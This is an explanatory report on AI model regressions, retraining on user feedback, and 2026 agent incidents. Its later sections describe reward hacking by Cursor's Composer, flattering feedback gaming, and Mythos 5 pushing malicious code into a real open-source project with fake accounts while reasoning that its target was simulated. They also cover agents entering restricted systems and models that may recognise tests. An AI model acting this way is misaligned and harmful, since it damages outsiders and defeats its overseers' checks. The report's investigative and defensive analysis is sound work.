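Afterwards Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change to examine, and Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer flags harmless code.

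The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place, and Anthropic took the line out. It did not publish the number of tasks or say how many of the other tests showed no drop. One test in a large set can easily show a drop by chance, though the same drop in two models makes chance less likely. Deleting a line has little downside, so moderate evidence was enough to act on.

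Anthropic also states that the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not identify. Removing one line from the full prompt measures that line's effect while the others are present, so the 3% may be partly due to an interaction between that line and another change.

The repair is in dispute. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after 20 April. Anthropic's account and the user's could both be true if Anthropic deleted the word limits but left more general requests for short answers. The user's workaround, a script that improved the output, only weakly supports Anthropic's diagnosis because it tried to correct five different problems at once, though InfoQ treats it as confirmation.

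### Testing changes in combination

As in the pharmacy case, three changes that can each be on or off give eight configurations. Testing each change alone covers only the original and the three versions with one change, and leaves the other four untested. Invented success rates for two of the Claude Code changes show what such testing can miss.

| | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted |
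|---|---|---|
| High effort | 70% | 69% |
| Medium effort | 69% | 62% |

Either change alone costs one point, which a company might accept. Together they cost eight. This could happen if the model at high effort worked out again what it had lost, and at medium effort usually did not bother. Statisticians call the extra loss an interaction, and calculate it by comparing the effect of one change with and without the other:

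(62 − 69) − (69 − 70) = −6 points

Anthropic has not published such figures, so nobody outside the company knows whether lower effort made the caching bug worse. The 2025 token selection fault is a clearer case of interaction. Removing the workaround would have been harmless if the approximate method had worked correctly, and the approximate method had done less visible damage while the workaround was in place. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for GPT-4o's flattery, saying that changes that looked good separately did harm when combined.

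### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the old version of a coding tool completes 70% of tasks and the new one 67%. An engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. For two separate sets of tasks, the number needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

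where *p*₀ is the old success rate and *p*₁ the new one. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.70 and 0.67, *n* is about 3,750.

If the fault affects only a tenth of requests, the average falls by 0.3 points, to 69.7%. Detecting a drop one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many tasks, or roughly 367,000 per version. The routing fault of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests. Even if all of those requests had failed, a 70% success rate would have fallen by 0.56 points, and detecting that would take about 106,000 tasks per version.

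So a company gains more from finding the affected requests than from running more tests of average performance. If its logs record which server handled each request, an engineer can compare the misrouted requests with the rest, and detecting a 3-point difference again takes about 3,750 of each. For the caching bug, the engineer would test only sessions resumed after an hour. Running both versions on the same tasks also reduces the number of tests needed. If their results differ on 10% of tasks, about 870 tasks are enough to detect a 3-point difference.

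Testing all eight configurations need not take eight times as many runs. The engineer can divide 7,500 runs equally among them, or about 940 each. Each of the three changes is then on in 3,750 runs and off in 3,750, the same comparison as before. Separate tests with a shared baseline would take 15,000 runs and would reveal nothing about combinations. However, interactions are harder to measure. With 7,500 runs, the test could detect an interaction of about 6 points, like the invented one above. Detecting one of 3 points would take about 30,000 runs.

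Public trackers of Claude's performance are far smaller. According to a creator of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, one tracker ran 50 such tasks once a day. The creator recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With 50 tasks and a true success rate of 70%, a day's score can easily be 13 points too high or too low, which makes it poor evidence of a fault. Users were nevertheless right that something was wrong. In the same discussion, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed that a fault had entered Claude Code on 26 January 2026 and that the team had rolled it back two days later.

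### The audit of 6,852 session files

A customer posted the most detailed complaint in early April 2026. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies the GitHub user behind it as Stella Laurenzo. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Vanik had Claude write the analysis from 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, recorded between 30 January and 1 April.

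| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The model had apparently stopped studying the code before changing it. InfoQ finds that the symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit less well. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in mid-February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. After the cut in reasoning effort on 4 March, the number fell only from 2.5 to 2.2. The data cover one week of the caching bug and none of the period with the length limit. In roughly the last week of data, interruptions nearly doubled again, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. The caching bug may have contributed, but interruptions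 had been rising since February.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, offered another possible cause of the February problems. On 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had made "adaptive thinking" the default, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic's April account does not list this as a fault. Cherny examined five conversations from another dissatisfied user and found that all the requests had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default effort setting as the cause. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and had reasoned at length on the turns it got right. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. The sample was small, but the check was a good one because it compared turns within the same sessions. Counting adaptive thinking as a fourth change would raise the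 number of configurations to sixteen.

The audit's main accusation has less support. Between 5 and 12 March Anthropic stopped showing users the model's reasoning, and the audit links this to the decline. Cherny replied that only the display had changed. The audit's own estimates favour him. They put the typical length of the reasoning at about 2,200 characters in early February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once it was hidden. The reasoning had become shorter before it disappeared from view. (The later estimates rely on a data field whose size had closely tracked the length of the reasoning while both were visible.)

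The audit also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. But the audit's figures for the period after 8 March show about 18% less reasoning outside working hours than during them, which does not fit a simple limit at peak times. In its 2025 investigation, Anthropic had denied reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

The customer's work changed during the same weeks, which weakens every comparison. The customer ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects by early March. The early period has only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 for 8–23 March, and Claude had deleted most of the January logs. A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the customer wrote it in response to those phrases, so it may not have been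 running earlier.

The audit is good evidence that this customer's sessions got worse, and given Anthropic's account, reduced reasoning is a plausible cause from March onwards. The audit cannot show how much each cause contributed. Reddit users proposed another cause, that Claude Code hands some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and shows this only in detailed logs. InfoQ notes that Anthropic did not address this.

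### Detecting silent changes from outside

Customers cannot inspect the servers that run a model, but they can test whether its behavior has changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that ordinary benchmarks barely distinguish a model from a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Comparing samples of text is a more direct approach. In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues applied a statistical test to linguistic features of the output to tell apart five OpenAI models and a version of Meta's Llama.

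*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a way to detect changes in AI services using the probabilities that some of them return. It costs about $0.14 a year for each service checked. Hourly checks of 189 services from ten providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not discuss the details.

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) requires access only to a model's text output. It uses prompts for which two tokens tie for the highest score. The odds between two tokens are exp(*d* / *T*), where *d* is the difference in their scores and *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a tie gives even odds, but a difference of 0.05 gives odds of about 148 to 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore turn a prompt with two common answers into a prompt with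 one.

To find such prompts, the researchers send many short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five prompts, then collect three more answers to each later and compare the two sets. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model that gives two answers equally often will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

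The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5. The method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the next best text-only method scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, the method found eight lasting changes. A provider's public log confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model had begun to go to an entirely different model. The method could not be used on about a fifth of the 131 services in a wider survey because they yielded no suitable prompts.

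A daily check of 15 requests would probably have missed the start of Claude's routing fault, because at a rate of 0.8%, one of them would reach a wrong server only about once in eight days. Methods for detecting partial changes require a copy of the genuine model for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from a service among answers from the auditor's own copy. If both come from the same model, every rank should be equally common. The auditor can use ordinary prompts, which a dishonest provider could not recognise as a test. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that substitute a cheaper model for some requests. It is designed to flag an honest service in at most 10% of audits, despite legitimate differences in hardware and settings. At that limit, a customer who audited an honest provider every week could expect about five false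 alarms a year. Outsiders can't use either method on Claude because its weights are not public.

Testing the API with any of these methods would not have found the 2026 faults, because the API had not changed. A result of "no change" would still have been useful, because it would have led investigators to suspect the program around the model rather than the model itself.

### Anthropic's reforms and later incidents

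After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised tests that could better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run them continuously on its live servers. Six months later, its tests again failed to reproduce what users were reporting. The company may still have kept its promise, because the new faults were in Claude Code and a test that sent requests straight to the servers would have missed them.

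The April 2026 reforms concern Claude Code itself. More employees will use the exact version customers have. Every change to the system prompt must pass a broad set of tests on each model, and Anthropic will run further ablations, removing single lines to measure their effect. New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a trial period and a staged rollout. Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions, and reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation.

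Staged rollouts could help most with overlapping faults if the company assigns users to each change at random and independently. It can then compare users with and without a change in the same week, while everything else varies equally in both groups. Anthropic was already releasing server changes to small groups first in 2025, but that did not help when its measurements were too noisy to show the damage.

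Later events have only partly tested the reforms. On 1 July 2026, a new version of Claude Code let agents continue without an answer if a person did not respond to a question within 60 seconds. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, found that the documentation did not cover the change until after the release. The feature was deliberate and would not necessarily have lowered scores on coding tests. The promised checks focus on intelligence, so they could easily miss a change in how much the program does without permission.

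Daily scores from outsiders are hard to use as a test of the reforms. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* records the share of coding tasks that Claude Code completed each day. If a tool's true success rate stayed at 65% and each day's score came from 50 tasks, the worst of 95 days would typically be around 48% by chance alone, so one bad day is weak evidence of a new fault.

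Faults that produce error messages are much easier to handle than faults that make answers slightly worse, because a server can automatically count failed requests but not slightly worse answers. On 27 November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began to fail unusually often, and Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) shows a fix six minutes after the first public notice.

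Claude Code also keeps changing quickly. Anthropic's *Changelog* had reached version 2.1.251 by late August, 135 version numbers after the release that ended the April faults, or about one a day. That version contained dozens of changes. One lets customers run their own code whenever the program switches models, which they could use to log the switches. Another fixed a bug that had silently overwritten some session transcripts, the kind of file the outside audit had depended on.

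## Coding models retrained on user feedback several times a day

Claude Code's almost daily releases changed the program around the model, but Cursor, a rival coding tool, has changed its models' weights several times a day. (SpaceX has since renamed it Grok Build, as Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.)

Cursor has retrained two coding models, Tab and Composer, on user feedback several times a day. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Composer is an agent that searches files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a request. Cursor has trained both partly through online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the reactions of people using the released product. Cursor's accounts of the method date from September 2025 to May 2026, and the method may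 have changed since.

### From a user's reaction to a new version

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version and collects billions of tokens from users' sessions.
2. Software converts signs that users were pleased or annoyed into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
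4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to look for significant losses. One of them, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

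Tab's cycle is shorter. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows at least 12 releases a day. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. The account does not mention any tests before release.

They explain Tab's reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is

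0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was mostly in fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now see 790, accept 253 and reject 537 instead of 750.

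### Why old data will not do

Tab's training uses a policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to move the weights:

∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*; θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, *J* for the average reward, *s* for the state of the user's code, *a* for the model's action, π for the probability that the model takes that action, and *R* for the reward. The program makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward was negative.

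In the formula, E is an average over the actions of the model being trained. After one update, the stored actions come from a slightly different model, so the formula no longer strictly holds. Suppose a version of Composer writes comments that are too long, and users reward the shorter ones. One update on their reactions shortens the comments. Ten updates on the same reactions could make the comments too short to be useful, because the data contain no complaints about short comments. Only reactions to a newer version would show that the training had gone too far.

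Simulated training can use somewhat older data and try the same task many times. In Sequoia Capital's May 2026 interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies Cursor's computing infrastructure, gives examples of 16 or 128 attempts at one task. A real user provides a single attempt, and if it goes wrong, that user receives bad code, whereas a failed simulation only wastes some computing time. To get fresh data, the company has to release each intermediate version to users.

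Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in the same interview that the company was trying to shorten the interval between retrainings but would later have to lengthen it, because agents are taking on longer tasks and users react only when a task is finished.

### How Composer avoided negative rewards

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer's live training.

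Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If, hypothetically, a success scores +1 and a failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call receives no score because it never enters the training data. Each penalty makes real attempts less likely and therefore other actions, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

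In the other case, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward function pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function.

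The arithmetic is the same as when Tab shows no suggestion. Tab's designers scored that as zero because they wanted fewer bad suggestions, whereas Composer's reward accidentally left two kinds of evasion unpenalized.

Cursor has also used AI monitoring tools to find reward hacking in simulated training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted function but recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. A fault found in simulation can be corrected before the model reaches users.

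Jackson and colleagues argue that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, but that users are more likely to catch it because they need working code and object when they don't get it. This is convincing for faults that users notice and dislike, such as constant questions from the model, but much less so for behaviour they enjoy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses the term "feedback gaming" for winning users' approval without serving their interests, and ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 fits the description.

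*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a smaller example, in which chatbot models were trained partly to win "Love" reactions from users. Messages that had earned this reaction often ended with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" Before this training, 0.72% of responses contained "bye". The share rose to 2.0% in a model trained with moderate weight on the reactions and to 2.8% in one trained with more. The latter model sometimes said "bye" over and over. The researchers limited the problem by trying different weights, but they regard it as unsolved.

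The comparable danger in code is an edit that works but contains a security hole. The user keeps the edit, so it counts as a success by the measure that improved in Cursor's A/B test.

### False alarms at twelve releases a day

If the tests before release have a 5% false alarm rate, 12 harmless releases a day will set off 0.6 false alarms on average, or about 219 a year. The chance of at least one on a given day is

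1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Composer's five-hour cycle would produce one about every four days at the same rate.

If an alarm only delays a release automatically, a false alarm does little harm, since users keep the current version for another cycle. False alarms are a much bigger problem if an engineer has to investigate each one. After a few dozen, engineers may also stop taking alarms seriously.

The company could repeat a failed test on new tasks and block the release only if the version fails again. Two false alarms in a row have a probability of 0.25%, so at 12 releases a day the company would wrongly block about one release a month. But a test that detects a real fault 80% of the time will detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time.

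Jackson and colleagues describe their tests as a check that an update is not worse than its predecessor. If the tests miss a fault, they run again on the next update two hours later, but comparing that update with the previous version will not reveal the fault, because both versions have it. It would be useful to also compare each update with a fixed older version, as in the FDA's guidance.

### Finding the version behind an incident

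Suppose Composer writes a payment function, and six weeks later a customer notices that it rounds some amounts wrongly. At one release every five hours, Cursor would have replaced the model about 200 times by then, and the version that wrote the function may have served users for only five hours.

Comparing complaints by version would not help much. If 60 people reported the same error over those six weeks, about three quarters of the 200 versions would have no reports, even if every version were equally faulty.

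With a snapshot of every version, an investigator could use binary search to find the update that made the error common. If there were 200 versions, she would start by replaying the customer's request many times on the hundredth. If the error was already common there, she would search the earlier versions next, and otherwise the later ones. Eight rounds would be enough. The method assumes that the error became common at one update and stayed common, so it can't identify a single responsible update if the error rate rose gradually over fifty of them.

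An incident may result from a series of updates rather than a single one. Composer asked too many questions because a rule in its reward function pushed successive versions in that direction. To test the effect of such a rule, an investigator would have to retrain the model from an early snapshot with the rule corrected. The stored data would be suitable for the first update. After that, the retrained model would behave differently from the one people used, and the data would not include users' reactions to the new behavior. The investigator could give the corrected model to new users, but they would make different requests.

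Even the model's name can be hard to find out. Cursor released its live-trained versions of Composer in Auto mode, which chooses a model for the user. A user on Cursor's forum asked the company to show which model and version had produced each response, because Auto did not show this.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes an open format for recording which lines of code an AI wrote. Each record must contain a time, but the model's name is optional and need not identify the exact version. If the name were just "Composer 1.5", an investigator would need the time and Cursor's release log to narrow down the version. The version would still be ambiguous during an A/B test, when several are in use at once. Companies can add their own fields to the format, so Cursor could include a version number for each response. The format does not cover which training data influenced the code.

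### Rolling back a model that keeps learning

Restoring old weights could be quick. Cursor distributes weights through the same system in live training as in simulated training, and Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that a transfer usually took under a minute, followed by a pause of perhaps 30 seconds while the servers switched over. By comparison, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to its previous model. However, Cursor's accounts of Tab and Composer don't describe a rollback, so it is unclear how long the company keeps old versions or whether it has ever restored one.

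Retraining can also undo a rollback. If Cursor had restored an earlier Composer without changing the reward for edits, the next few updates would probably have taught it to avoid risky edits again. The company therefore has to pause training when it rolls back, and correct the reward before resuming.

Faults can return through the data as well. Suppose a version of Composer often leaves out a security check, and users accept its code for a week. If Cursor later trains on those sessions, it will reward the omission again. Using only fresh data in the live loop reduces this risk, but the sessions could still be used to train another model. In May 2026 Cursor was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, using the two companies' combined data.

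The affected code remains in customers' projects even after the sessions are deleted. A restored model will read those files and may copy their style, as Grok 4 picked up "MechaHitler" from web pages about its predecessor. If users accept the copies, training on even fresh data will reintroduce the fault. Cursor could search for affected code and warn the customers, but only if it knows which model version wrote which lines.

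A company can also repair the model by training it further with a corrected reward, which keeps the improvements made since the fault began. Cursor seems to have dealt with the excess of questions this way. The method is reasonable for an annoyance, but users still have faulty versions until the new training takes effect, so for a security hole it would be safer to first restore a version from before the fault.

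### What to keep, and what it costs

| Record | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot of each version | Replay the request and search for when the fault appeared |
| Training batches and their rewards | Find the examples that taught the fault, and keep them out of later training |
| Every version of the reward code | Look for unintended incentives |
| Version that produced each response | Link an incident to a snapshot and find other affected users |
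| Test results and the software used for them | Check what the company knew at release |

Storing a year of Composer 2 snapshots would cost less than $2,000 a month, at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month. The model's weights take up about a terabyte, and a five-hour cycle produces some 1,750 versions a year, but most weights barely change between versions. In an example from Fireworks, the difference between neighbouring snapshots averaged 20.3 gibibytes, about 2% of the full model. At that size, saving one full copy a week and only the differences in between would take fewer than 90 terabytes for the year. Live training may need more space, because Cassano says its updates are very large.

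However, each difference is defined against an earlier snapshot, so rebuilding Friday's version may require Monday's full copy and every difference since. One damaged file could make the rest of the week's versions unusable. Fireworks' format includes checksums, which can reveal damage but not repair it.

Even a perfect copy of the model may not reproduce an answer. Composer 2 sends each token through a few of its 384 "experts", or separate parts of the network. Dzhulgakov explains that a tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, which makes the difference larger. During training, Cursor records which experts were selected and uses the same ones when it recalculates the result. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this for simulated training, but the same record could make the replay of an incident more accurate.

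Training batches take little space to store, at about 4 gigabytes per billion tokens of text. The bigger problem with keeping them is privacy, because they can contain customers' unpublished code and passwords left in files. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may store prompts, code and editing actions and train on them if a customer has switched off Privacy Mode. If the mode is on, it does not train on the customer's data. ConductAtlas, which keeps dated copies of such policies, recorded the same wording in September 2026.

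Cursor could limit the harm by encrypting the batches, restricting access to them and deleting them after a fixed period unless an investigation is open. The company could keep the record of which version produced each response for years, because that record doesn't need to contain any code. But deleting a batch would not remove its influence from the weights, and old snapshots might still reproduce pieces of a customer's code.

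Cursor's Privacy Mode limits the data available for retraining and for investigating incidents. If banks and hospitals use it more than other customers do, a fault that mainly affects their kind of software would produce few rewards or penalties, so retraining would be slow to correct it. When one of these customers reports a bad edit, Cursor may have no text to replay, and the customer's own files and change history might be the only evidence.

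## Harmful actions by AI agents in 2026 and how they were investigated

Faulty code from Composer stays in the files of the customer who asked for it, but an agent with internet access can also act on other people's systems. This happened twice in the summer of 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a restricted Australian health data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. In July, an agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

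### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models could do in a cyberattack. In July, it ran 122 tests in which agents based on seven models tried to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the setup differed from any product sold to the public. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity.

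In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 could not solve the task by permitted means. It chose a real open-source project unrelated to the test, submitted malicious code to it and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

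AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in ten runs. Nine of those runs were among Mythos 5's 43 (21%), and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. These rates are rough, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. The outside web was therefore part of each run's configuration and could change between runs.

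AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with this mistake. But agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions, so correcting the mistake would not have fully prevented the problem. AISI also did not specifically tell the agents to leave people and systems on the internet alone.

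On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The agents had been misbehaving on and off since 25 July.

### Replaying the attack with different information

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, better information should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

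When the record of a task grows too long for an agent's memory, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a separate program with no internet access simulated the replies of GitHub and other services. The researchers also asked the model directly whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

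Mythos 5's answers changed as the researchers added information. After about four additions, it more often than not called the attack harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 additions it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

By the counterfactual test, the lack of a ban was a cause of the attack at this point in the run, but the lack of information about the maintainer apparently was not. A ban would probably have prevented most such attacks, but a tester could not have relied on it. With only 25 runs, the true rate of attacks despite the ban could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The ban tested was in the model's own summary, and one in the original instructions might have worked better.

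Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behaviour "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. It made more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, and all of them favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

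The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so sound evidence supported that conclusion, and a model that reached it had less need of bad arguments. A replay in which the target really was part of the exercise would test whether the model argued equally badly for the opposite conclusion when that suited its task.

### How newer models compared

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated security tasks and gave them to eight models. Each task began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it.

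| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
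| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates do not estimate how often the models would attack in ordinary use, because the filters were off and every task began after earlier attempts had failed. A low rate also does not necessarily mean that a model was unwilling to attack. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly cited obstacles as the reason, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. OpenAI's next two models went further, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports.

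The fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that newer models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, much less often than newer Claude models.

A simple calculation indicates how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, its measured rate is

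0.6 × (1 − *a*)

For this to equal 0.3%, *a* must be 99.5%. A share this high is possible because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. But if Mythos 5.1 failed to recognise even one test in twenty, recognition alone would leave a rate of 3%, ten times the measured rate, so something else must also have improved.

The improvement also depended on where the test began. The replays of the July incident started from Mythos 5's summary, and in them Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 never did. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. An operator who replaced a misbehaving model mid-task and kept its summary therefore could not count on the new model to stop.

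### What a replay cannot reproduce

Nobody could repeat the July run on the real internet, because doing so would have put the maintainer at risk again and AISI had already worked with GitHub to remove what the agent left there. The researchers' simulator could draw on the original transcripts for GitHub's replies, but once a replay diverged from the original run, it had to generate replies with no real ones to draw on.

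GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of the simulated tasks that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of the replays of the July incident. Its 32% figure is hard to interpret, since a model that thinks nobody can be hurt might behave differently on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks nobody can be hurt, because Mythos 5 wrote that its target was simulated when the target was a real person.

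### Keeping old models and transcripts

A replay also requires the original weights. Outside testers normally reach a model through the developer's service, so AISI can repeat its tests on Mythos 5 only while Anthropic makes the model available. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This is valuable for investigations, but the commitment doesn't include letting outsiders run the models. To replay the July run, Anthropic and AISI would also need the task instructions, tools and filter settings.

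The commitment also does not clearly cover every test version, and test versions can cause incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic found that case only in August. It had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found no further cases of similar severity. AISI also searched its archive, and had scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK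 cyber test*. Both searches were possible only because the organisations had kept their test records.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles the dates from OpenAI's account and press reports.

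| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

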